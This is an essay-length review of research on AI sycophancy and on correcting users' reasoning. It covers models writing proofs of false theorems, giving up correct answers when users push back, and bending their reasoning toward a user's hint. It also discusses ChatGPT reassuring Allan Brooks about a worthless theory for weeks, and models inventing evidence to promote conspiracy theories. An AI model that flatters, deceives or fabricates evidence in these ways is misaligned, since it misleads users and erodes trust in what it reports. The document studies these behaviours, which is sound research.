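Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) built *BrokenMath* to test this, using more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. They gave GPT-5-mini each problem with its solution and had it write a plausible but demonstrably false version. A medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then improved the wording and discarded versions that were meaningless or too easy to see through, which left 504. One original problem asks for all the functions that satisfy a certain equation. The altered version asks for a proof that some nonzero function satisfies it, though none does. Other altered versions ask for a proof that a wrong number is right, or for a winning strategy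 from a losing position.

Models then had to prove the altered statements, with no hint that anything was wrong. GPT-5 offered proofs of 29% of them, the lowest rate among ten models. The rate was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.6% for o4-mini and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user against the evidence. Part of it is probably an inability to do the mathematics. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false versions when it couldn't solve the original, but only 21.5% when it could. The 21.5% is more worrying because GPT-5 could prove the true theorem in those cases and still produced a proof of the false one.

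The simplest remedy, telling the model to check a statement before proving it, was also the most effective. It cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34 points, to about 36%. But most of the gains came from replies in which the model proved the correct theorem instead, without mentioning the change. That is better than a false proof, but the user may never learn that the original claim was wrong.

Having a small model, Qwen3 4B, repeatedly check and revise its own proof lowered its rate by 12.5 points. Choosing the best of four attempts lowered it by 5.4 points, and retraining the model on good replies lowered it by less than five. Asking models how confident they were and selecting replies on that basis made little difference.

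In another experiment, the researchers put the false theorem in the model's own earlier message, so that the model appeared to have proposed it. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 points. This matters in long conversations, where an assistant often helps write the theory it later has to judge.

The same group then built BrokenArXiv, which applies the method to claims from research papers published between February and April 2026. A model passes if it identifies the claim as false or admits that it can't prove it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports these scores beside the same models' scores on real research problems:

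| Model | Rejecting false research claims | Solving research problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 14.2% | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 58.0% |

Mathematical skill explains only part of this. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost equally good at solving research problems, but GPT-5.4 scores more than twice as high at rejecting false claims. Yet GPT-5.4, the grader whose marks matched the human ones, still failed most of this test. The comparison isn't exact, because research claims are harder to assess than olympiad proofs, but it suggests that a model can be good at finding errors when asked and still not look for them otherwise. GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.4, so models released since the spring of 2026 may well do better still.

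### False alarms

Every claim in BrokenArXiv is false, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) show how misleading the scores can be. They trained a small model on about 3,000 pairs of statements, each containing a true statement from a research paper and an altered, false version. The model's score on one version of BrokenArXiv rose from 40% to 87%.

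They then gave it 200 true and 200 false statements. It rejected 79% of the false ones, but also 51.5% of the true ones. Before training, it had rejected about 38% of each and reached no verdict on another 38% of the statements. Training therefore made it somewhat better at telling true statements from false ones, since the gap between the two rejection rates grew from about zero to 27.5 points. But much of the jump from 40% to 87% came from a greater tendency to answer "false", whether or not the statement was true.

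Suppose one in ten of the arguments users send is flawed, and an assistant has this model's error rates. Out of 1,000 arguments, it would reject 79 of the 100 flawed ones and about 464 of the 900 sound ones, so about 15% of its rejections would be correct. A user who concluded that a rejected argument is 79% likely to be flawed, because the assistant catches 79% of flawed arguments, would be repeating the mistake in step 4.

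A frontier model should have much better error rates than this one, but the same arithmetic applies to it. The rarer flawed arguments are, the lower an assistant's false-alarm rate must be for its rejections to be reliable. If one argument in ten is flawed, an assistant that catches 90% of the flawed arguments and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones is mistaken in half its rejections.

### Standing by a correct answer

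A user may disagree even after an assistant correctly identifies the faulty step. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), Boshi Wang and colleagues had a simulated user defend wrong solutions to problems that ChatGPT had solved correctly. ChatGPT abandoned its correct answer in 22% to more than 70% of cases, depending on the type of problem.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models abandon a correct answer much more often when an objection includes detailed but wrong reasoning than when it gives only a different answer. They put multiple-choice questions to eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and challenged each model's answer with a different answer from another model. When the first answer was correct, the models switched to the wrong one in 45% of cases if the challenge included the other model's full reasoning, 34% if half of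 that reasoning was missing, and 16% if the challenge gave only the answer.

Tone mattered even more, and a user who sounds sure can overturn a correct diagnosis more easily than one who argues for a wrong one. The earlier challenges used neutral wording and asked the model to assess the other answer. When the user just said "The answer should be C", with no reasons, the models gave up a correct answer in 76% of cases. They may have taken the phrase to come from someone who had the answer key.

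Giving in is sometimes right. When the model's first answer was wrong and the challenge was correct, full reasoning changed the answer in 66% of cases. About half the first answers in the experiment were correct, so switching at these rates raised accuracy from about 50% to about 61%. The more accurate an assistant is, the more correct answers it can lose by deferring. For example, if an assistant were right 90% of the time and the user had the correct answer whenever it was wrong, switching at the same rates would lower its accuracy to about 56%.

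Most of the models judged the same disagreements better outside a conversation. When Kim and Khashabi showed GPT-4.1 both answers side by side and asked which was more accurate, it abandoned its correct answer in 13% of cases, compared with 24% when a user raised the other answer as an objection. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 43% and 80%. Only GPT-4o mini did worse when it saw the answers side by side.

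*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, August 2026), a much larger study, found lower rates but a similar effect of conversation. It covered 1.2 million trials on medical questions with five open-weight models. The models endorsed a false claim in 2.5% of trials when it appeared in the user's first message, and in 7% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. An earlier medical benchmark, SycEval, found the reverse, so the effect of timing may depend on the models and the wording.

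The model gave in to 9% of those later challenges from users who said they were physicians and 5% of those from laypeople. It still gave in to 6.3% of challenges when its instructions included the verified answer, compared with 7.8% when they didn't.

Invented sources in a first message raised the rate at which models accepted the false claim, from 2% with no source to 3.1% with several, but in a later challenge they lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7%. The models' written reasoning shows that they examined the fake sources more closely when they had already answered. This is compatible with the finding that reasons make a challenge more persuasive, because an argument gives the model steps that it may find convincing, whereas a citation gives it one more claim to doubt.

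In the later challenges, GPT-OSS-120B gave in less than 1% of the time, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave in 14% of the time. Results varied more between questions than between models, so a benchmark's choice of questions can make the same model look firm or weak. Because every challenge in this study was false, a model that never gave in would have scored perfectly.

### Reasoning that hides the agreement

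Models that reason before answering are mostly harder to sway. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on about 3,000 questions with correct answers and as many without. The researchers added a hint favoring a particular answer, either from the user ("I think the answer might be…") or from a Stanford professor. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

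On questions that o3-mini had answered correctly without a hint, it adopted the user's wrong suggestion 5.5% of the time when it answered directly and 1.3% when it reasoned first. It adopted the professor's wrong suggestion more often, at 21.8% and 11.6% respectively. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raising its rate for the user's suggestion from 8% to 17%. All six models are old, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact rates.

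A model can reason through a problem and still give in to a user's hint about the answer. Feng and colleagues examined cases in which reasoning had made the model more likely to follow the hint, and found calculation errors, invented facts and contradictions that led to the suggested answer. On questions without a correct answer, the models gave one-sided arguments that left out the trade-offs. The hints barely changed the length, vocabulary, sentence structure or emotional tone of the reasoning, so a user can't tell from the style whether the assistant worked out that an argument is sound or found a way to agree with it. To find out, the user has to check the steps, which is what they wanted help with.

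The researchers also used a technique that estimates, from a model's internals, which answer it is leaning towards as it writes. In the three smaller open models they tested, that answer often changed along the way, so whether a model would agree with the user wasn't settled once it had read the question. A model could start reasoning independently and still end up agreeing.

### The case of Allan Brooks

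Most of these experiments stop after one or two messages, but real conversations can last for weeks. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed the conversation from its transcript in The New York Times that August. Over 21 days and about 300 hours, it led to a new theory of mathematics in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT treated the theory as a major discovery and told Brooks that it could be used to break the encryption that protects the internet.

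The theory was worthless. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which told him the chance that it was true was close to zero.

The reporters later had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude pick up the original conversation at various points, and both carried on much as ChatGPT had, so Gemini was not simply the more sensible chatbot. One case can't establish a cause, but this one is consistent with experiments in which models judged a disagreement better from outside the conversation and were more likely to "prove" a false theorem when they seemed to have proposed it themselves. A user who wants an honest check can start a new conversation, present the argument without saying whose it is, and ask for the first step that fails.

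### Why agreement misleads even a rational user

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that even a perfectly rational person could be misled by a chatbot if they didn't know that it chose its evidence to suit them, so Brooks was not necessarily gullible.

Their example is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind them. Suppose the true rule is "three even numbers", and the only other candidate is "three even numbers that go up in twos". Suppose also that one in ten possible even triples goes up in twos, and that the user thinks the two rules equally likely.

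The user guesses "up in twos", and an agreeable chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. This triple would be ten times as likely to come up under the user's narrow rule as under the true one, because a tenth as many triples fit the narrow rule. The user's confidence in the wrong rule should therefore rise from 50% to about 91%, and to 99% after a second example of the same kind. The user's arithmetic is correct. Their only mistake is to believe that the true rule produced the examples, when the chatbot chose them to fit the user's guess. A chatbot that picked even triples at random would have had a 90% chance of refuting the guess with its first example.

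The general argument takes a few lines. Let p(h) be the user's belief in a rule h after seeing 2-4-6. The user states a guess, h\*, and the chatbot replies with an example d that fits it. The user then updates by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) ÷ Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the possible rules. Now consider many such users, who make each guess as often as their beliefs would suggest. The chance that one of them receives example d is Σ p(d | h\*) p(h\*), which is the same sum. To get the average belief after the reply, multiply the two expressions and add up over all the examples. The sums cancel:

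average of p(h | d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

So on average the users get no closer to the truth, though each becomes more certain. In the example, half of them guess the narrow rule and end up 91% sure of it. The other half guess the true rule and see random even triples, which rule out the narrow rule nine times out of ten. In the remaining cases the triples happen to fit the narrow rule, and these users also end up 91% sure of it. The average belief in the narrow rule is 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.91, which is still 50%.

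Batista and Griffiths then tried the puzzle on 557 people, who worked with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples:

| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
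| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed examples that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Showed examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions on choosing examples, had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about which examples to show. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so people who were flattered did no worse than those who used the ordinary chatbot.

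The puzzle is abstract and nobody had anything at stake, so these effects may differ in size for a belief that someone cares about. Before the last confidence rating, 16% of the random group dropped out, compared with 2% of the confirming group, which could distort the comparison of their confidence. Counterexamples lowered people's confidence sharply, but the case for them is weaker than the table suggests, because the difference between 14.1% and 8.4% could easily be chance and most people who saw their own rule fail never found the right one.

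## What happens when people are shown the flaw in their reasoning?

The counterexamples in the number puzzle showed people that their guess was wrong, but not why. A reply that points out the flaw in an argument explains why, but the user still has to judge whether the assistant is right. That can be hard, because people judge arguments partly by whether they like the conclusion.

### Believable conclusions

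Psychologists call this tendency belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages that each contained two premises, and asked whether a conclusion followed. In one passage, the premises were that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises could be true and the conclusion would be false. Swapping "addictive things" and "cigarettes" in the premises produces a valid argument for the same conclusion.

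They repeated the experiment with 64 students and then with 32, and the last group had firmer instructions to say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage. These are the shares of arguments that the students accepted:

| Argument | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
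| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The gap between valid and invalid arguments measures discernment, the ability to tell good arguments from bad ones rather than simply doubting everything more. The gap was 0, 20 and 24 points for believable conclusions and 38, 49 and 47 points for unbelievable ones. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 people were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

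Someone who asks an assistant to check an argument usually believes the conclusion, which is when people are worst at finding faults. Belief bias can also make the correction hard to accept. The count of 1,000 people is a good argument for a conclusion that sounds false, and the students accepted valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions only about half the time. Counting people is easier than working through a syllogism, so our user may do better, but a reply that gives only the 9% figure would be easy to dismiss.

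Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. They also consider another explanation, that the students felt free to go with their beliefs because the premises of the invalid arguments didn't contradict the conclusions. People who reason this way confuse "this could be true" with "this follows", and they might take "step 4 doesn't follow" to mean "you aren't ill". The assistant can prevent that by adding that the user may still be ill.

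The students also explained their reasoning aloud. In *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task*, Lambell, Evans and Handley report that belief mainly influenced those who mentioned the conclusion first, while those who started from the premises reasoned better. This is a weak reason to begin a reply at the faulty step, since good reasoners may be more likely to start with the premises.

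### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) had people judge their own arguments without realizing the arguments were theirs. They gave 237 people five logic problems online and asked them to choose an answer to each and explain it. They then showed the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and let people change their minds. On one problem, they told people they had given an answer they hadn't, and presented their real answer and explanation as the other participant's.

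Afterwards, 53% of people said they had noticed a switch. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. This group rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers, so the share with the correct answer rose from 41% to 62%.

A second experiment, with 174 people, produced nearly the same result. Those who missed the switch rejected 69% of their bad arguments and 43% of their good ones. This time, people had first given a quick answer, then justified it in writing, and could change their answer as they did so. Writing the justification did little to help them catch mistakes, since they changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones.

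Some people may have stuck with whatever answer the screen showed as theirs, but that can't explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. A more serious problem is that people who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the switch, and the analysis excluded those who noticed. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the study, points out that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention.

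An assistant shouldn't deceive users about whose argument they are reading. It could instead ask, "If a friend sent you these six steps, where would you object?" Trouche and colleagues didn't test a question like this, and it may not work on someone who knows the argument is their own.

### Taking an argument apart

In *Deconstructing climate misinformation to identify reasoning errors*, Cook, Ellerton and Kinkead (2018) set out a procedure for finding the fault in a misleading argument, intended for people with no training in climate science. One of their examples is the claim that the climate has changed naturally before, so the current change is natural too. The procedure has six steps:

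1. Identify the claim, without changing its meaning.
2. Write out the premises and the conclusion. Here the premises are that natural processes changed the climate in the past and that the climate is changing now. The conclusion is that natural processes are changing it now.
3. Decide whether the conclusion claims to be certain or only likely. This one makes a definite claim, so Cook and colleagues hold it to the standard of deductive validity.
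4. Check whether the conclusion follows. It doesn't, because a different cause could be at work this time. Then look for a hidden premise that would repair the argument, such as the assumption that anything which didn't cause past changes can't be causing this one.
5. Check whether any word changes its meaning. "Climate change" can refer both to slow changes in the past and to the much faster one now.
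6. Check whether the premises are true. The hidden premise from step 4 is implausible for anything that can have more than one cause.

They applied the procedure to 42 common arguments against human-caused warming and found that all of them failed.

The third step is stricter than it looks. People often state a conclusion flatly when they only mean that it is likely, and past natural changes could be weak evidence that this one is natural too. The procedure counts such an argument as a failed refutation regardless of how much weight it deserves. An assistant that applied the same rule to users would often reject arguments that were merely weak.

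The fifth step also takes more expertise than the procedure is supposed to require. Cook and colleagues clear up the ambiguity by adding the premise that the climate is changing faster than natural processes can explain, which a reader would have to learn from climate scientists. Without that premise, a reader can still use the procedure to undercut the argument, but not to show that people are warming the planet.

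### Parallel arguments

Most people don't know formal logic, so Cook and colleagues recommend using a parallel argument to show that an inference fails. The parallel argument has the same structure but an obviously false conclusion. Their example is the argument that because a swan once died without human involvement, humans are not the cause when this swan is dying. By that reasoning, nobody could ever be guilty of shooting a swan.

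The belief-bias experiments suggest why this could work. Students accepted between 66% and 92% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 6% to 13% when it was not. A parallel argument takes an inference that the user finds convincing and attaches it to a conclusion that they will want to reject. For the medical test, an assistant could write:

> Nearly all professional basketball players are tall. Your neighbor is tall. By the reasoning in step 4, your neighbor is almost certainly a professional basketball player.

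The flaw is the same, since most tall people don't play basketball for a living, just as most people with a positive test aren't ill. But professional players are far rarer than the disease. Suppose one man in 100,000 is a player, and 90% of players and 9% of other men count as tall. A tall man then has about one chance in 10,000 of being a player. A user who assumed that illness was just as unlikely after a positive test might ignore a result that had raised their risk from 1% to 9%.

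A less absurd parallel can keep the original numbers:

> There are 1,000 people in a concert hall, and ten of them are in the orchestra. Nine of those ten are wearing black, and so are about 89 people in the audience. You pass someone in black in the foyer. By the reasoning in step 4, that person is 90% likely to be in the orchestra.

The orchestra example leads to the right answer, 9 in 98, but the user has to think for a moment to see that 90% is wrong. An assistant could use the basketball player example to show that the reasoning is flawed, then the orchestra example to show how large the error is.

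The user may object that doctors designed the test to detect a disease, while nobody wears black to help strangers identify musicians. The difference doesn't matter, because the calculation depends only on the rates, but the user has to recognize that. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* warns that analogies can mislead people who misunderstand which features are relevant. It also suggests that replying to science denial with memes may be counterproductive, so an analogy that reads as a joke at the user's expense is risky.

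### Exposing the fault or supplying the facts

Two psychologists at the University of Erfurt compared two kinds of rebuttal in six online experiments with 1,773 people. In most of them, participants read or heard a debate in which a speaker argued against a vaccine, for example by demanding that it be 100% safe. An advocate for science could answer with a topic rebuttal, which gives facts such as the vaccine's safety record, or a technique rebuttal, which exposes the faulty reasoning, in this case by explaining that no medical product can be 100% safe. Some participants got both rebuttals, and others got neither.

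Technique rebuttals and topic rebuttals worked about equally well. Technique rebuttals improved people's attitudes to vaccination and their intention to get vaccinated by about 0.31 standard deviations each. Topic rebuttals improved attitudes by 0.21 and intentions by 0.33. These averages include one experiment on climate change, where the speaker didn't measurably reduce people's intention to act. Using both rebuttals was not clearly better than using one, and neither backfired, even among US conservatives. The experiments didn't measure whether people got better at spotting an impossible demand, and someone can come to favor a vaccine without improving at this.

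*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* reused the vaccine debate in three laboratory experiments. The experiments tested whether outnumbering the denier or warning the audience beforehand helps, so they don't replicate the comparison between the two rebuttals. The researchers chose not to recruit committed deniers because they rarely change their minds.

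Vraga, Kim and Cook tested logic-based corrections, which explain the fallacy in a false claim, on misinformation about climate change, gun control and the HPV vaccine. They report in *Testing Logic-based and Humor-based Corrections for Science, Health, and Political Misinformation* (2019) that the corrections reduced false beliefs only about the vaccine.

Logic-based corrections did better than fact-based ones the next year in *Testing the Effectiveness of Correction Placement and Type on Instagram* (Vraga, Kim and colleagues, 2020). According to Cook's Cranky Uncle blog post *Which counters misinformation better*, participants saw an Instagram post claiming that emitting carbon dioxide is good because it is plant food. The fact-based correction explained that plants also need a comfortable temperature and a steady supply of water. The logic-based correction explained that the claim was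 an oversimplification, using a cartoon that made a parallel argument about ice cream.

Correcting the claim with facts and correcting it with logic worked equally well when the correction came after the claim. When the claim came last, it canceled the effect of the facts but not of the logic. In a conversation with an assistant, the user's argument comes first, and logic had no advantage in that order. It might have one later, if the user met the same argument again. The cartoon and the explanation appeared together, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the parallel argument helped.

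There is some evidence that people can apply an explanation of a fallacy to a new case. Cook and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which participants read how campaigns use fake experts to cast doubt on science. The explanation made them less susceptible to a misleading petition by supposed climate experts, even though it never mentioned the petition. *New Publication* (2026), on Skeptical Science, a website Cook founded, reports that this kind of correction worked across the political spectrum.

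Across experiments on science misinformation, corrections have a modest average benefit. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) estimates it at 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who sees a correction has a more accurate belief than about 65% of those who don't.

Wrong corrections can be persuasive too. In three experiments in the UK, Germany and Italy, *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* found that replies calling true news false made people believe that news less. An assistant that wrongly claims to have found a fault in a sound argument could talk the user out of a true belief.

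### Readers and authors

In the experiments that compared logic with facts, people read or heard someone else's argument. Our user worked out the six steps alone, and Trouche and colleagues found that people are less critical of their own reasoning. The effect sizes from these experiments, and the finding that logic and facts worked equally well, may therefore not apply to our user.

Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2020), in *You're definitely wrong, maybe*, came a little closer to this question by correcting 2,228 people who had said they would share a false news story. They varied how firmly the correction was worded and how much it explained, but neither made much difference to whether people replied or accepted the correction. People who scored higher on analytic and open-minded thinking were more receptive to every version.

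Tone also seems to matter little to bystanders. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,226 Americans in which hostility had trivial to small effects on a speaker's persuasiveness. Bystanders aren't the target of the hostility, though, so this result doesn't justify an assistant being rude to a user. Studies of AI dialogues with people who hold conspiracy beliefs, and of feedback on students' own errors, are closer to the user's situation.

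### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

A contrastive explanation gives reasons why one answer is better than a particular alternative. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether such explanations teach people more when the alternative is a mistake they are likely to make. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, but many people would choose resistance training. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favor of pilates. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

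People solved five problems alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then five more alone. The last five measure unassisted accuracy, which is how often a person judges new cases correctly after the assistant is gone. The figures adjust for how well people did on the first five:

| Help with the 14 problems | Unassisted accuracy | Felt autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | Higher |
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 39% | Lower |
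| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% | Higher |
| Comparison with the person's own answer | 43% | Lower |
| Comparison with a predicted mistake | 47% | Higher |

People learned more from explanations that anticipated a likely mistake than from ordinary ones, but they did about equally well on the 14 problems with either kind. The scores were 47% and 43%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment tested people immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the learning lasted.

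A reply that locates the flaw most resembles the comparison with the person's own answer, because both come after the person has committed to a conclusion. People in that group learned about as much as the best group, but they felt less competent and less free. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that an AI that critiques every decision can seem like a micromanager. Someone who has asked for their argument to be checked may mind less.

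The assistant could also present the error as a common one by saying, "Many people take the 90% as their own chance of being ill, but it is the share of ill people who test positive." The most successful explanations in the experiment used similar wording, saying that many people choose the alternative. But people in the experiment saw that wording before they answered, so it might not have the same effect on someone who has already made the error.

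Feeling autonomous is different from having epistemic autonomy. People felt as free with a random alternative as with a well-chosen one, and neither how autonomous nor how competent they felt correlated with how much they learned. So asking users whether a reply respected their judgement wouldn't reveal whether it had improved their judgement.

None of the explanations protected people from the AI's mistakes. The researchers had made it recommend the wrong exercise in about 29% of cases, and people followed its bad advice 58% of the time with ordinary explanations and 59% when it responded to their answer. Earlier studies had found that people who answer first are less likely to follow bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspect this benefit disappeared because the AI was more persuasive when it argued directly against each person's answer.

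## What happens when the assistant disputes the conclusion with evidence?

Much of the evidence on disputing a user's conclusion comes from experiments in which an AI argues with people about conspiracy theories. Like our user, these people give their own reasons for a view they hold. Most of the theories are false, so an accurate reply should usually weaken people's belief in them.

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence behind it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, and people rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis included only those who chose 50 or more. A randomly chosen group then talked to a model that was given their reasons and told to talk them out of the theory. The rest talked to the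 model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. After three rounds, which took about eight minutes, everyone rated the same sentence again.

Belief fell 16.8 points further in the first group than in the second, and 12.3 points further when the researchers repeated the experiment. They contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded. The results were surprising because a common view in psychology was that conspiracy theories satisfy needs such as certainty or a sense of being special, and that evidence would therefore do little to reduce belief in them.

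A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model to be true and one to be misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the MK-Ultra experiments. The model argued against those too, but belief in them didn't fall. Very few people were involved, so this is only weak evidence that an AI can talk people out of false beliefs more easily than true ones, and later experiments suggest otherwise.

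### Which parts of the dialogue mattered

The same three researchers then changed one feature of the dialogue at a time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report two experiments with 2,193 people in total, the first using GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2:

| Experiment | What people got | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| First | Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
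| First | Model told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| First | Warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Rated sentence without their own evidence in it | 13.3 |
| First | First rating before they described their evidence | 10.3 |
| First | Model told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
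| Second | One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Second | Unrelated conversation | 1.4 |

The researchers randomly assigned people to versions, so differences within an experiment reflect what the researchers changed. In the first experiment, only the version without evidence clearly did worse than the standard dialogue. The other versions may also have differed from it, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. In the second experiment, the single message kept about 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to all of it, which suggests that most of the benefit can come from an assistant's first reply.

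The model that avoided evidence still had instructions to make clear that it thought the theory was false. It otherwise used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11. Belief fell by 3.8 points, not much more than the 1.4 points after an unrelated conversation in the second experiment. Simple disagreement from an AI therefore seems to do little to change people's beliefs. Without supporting figures, "I wouldn't start treatment now" probably wouldn't persuade our user much.

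The version told only to inform is a better model for an assistant. It was instructed to set out the main evidence, explain why each claim was true or false, and answer the person's own points in detail, all of which an assistant can do without trying to win the argument.

The warning is relevant to Fantl's worry about admitting to a believer that one's mind is made up. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken the effect, although the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6 points. The warning was also incomplete, because the same instructions described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental".

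### Answering the reasons and the conclusion together

None of these conditions tested a reply that only disputed the conclusion. The model had each person's reasons for believing the theory, and it usually answered those reasons as well as arguing against the conclusion. In conversations about the moon landings, for instance, one of its claims was that a horizontal rod along the top of the Apollo flag held it out. This undercuts the argument that the flag was waving in a wind, but it doesn't show that anyone went to the moon. Another claim was that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked landing secret for over 50 years, which is a reason to think the conclusion is false.

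The researchers had GPT-4o rate the model's first message in each conversation for 16 strategies, then used a statistical method to group strategies that tended to occur together. Pointing out inconsistencies and fallacies fell in the same group as citing contrary evidence and offering other explanations, so we can't tell from the data how much each contributed. The version without evidence doesn't separate them either, because its instructions ruled out critical thinking and reasoning as well as counterevidence.

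Belief fell about 4.9 points further for each standard deviation increase in the messages' use of this group of strategies, and 3.2 points further for the same increase in citing sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. These results are correlational. The model chose its approach partly in response to what the person had written, and someone who gives a specific, checkable reason may be easier both to rebut and to persuade. Those who had changed their minds mostly mentioned facts and logic, which is consistent with the ratings, but people don't always know what persuaded them.

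No condition had the model only ask questions, so the evidence on questioning is indirect. Questioning fell loosely into the same group of strategies as building rapport, and the model told to inform used far less of that group without any detectable loss of effectiveness. This suggests that a reply full of evidence can probably do without questions, but it doesn't show whether questions would work without evidence.

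The researchers also considered whether people had given up only their evidence and not the conclusion. Suppose the rated sentence was "The moon landing was faked, as the waving flag shows". Someone could learn about the rod holding up the flag and lower their rating while still believing that the landing was faked. To test for this, the researchers left people's evidence out of the sentence, and belief fell just as much. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the standard instructions already told the model writing the sentence to focus on the basic claim. But this means that people in both versions were mostly rating the conclusion itself, and their belief in it fell.

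Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Of those who began the second experiment with a belief rating above 50, 23% ended below 50 after the standard dialogue, 17% after the single message and 1.5% after the unrelated conversation. It is hard to tell from the ratings whether the others were stubborn, because someone with four reasons for a theory may have heard good answers to only two of them.

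### Models that argue for the false side

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), released in January 2026, reports experiments in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories as well as against them. The current version covers four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against that theory. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

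| Model | Change when it argued against | Change when it argued for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the last column mostly shows how far a model can mislead people. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. Ordinary GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After the AI corrected the false claims in a second conversation, that confidence dropped to 10%.

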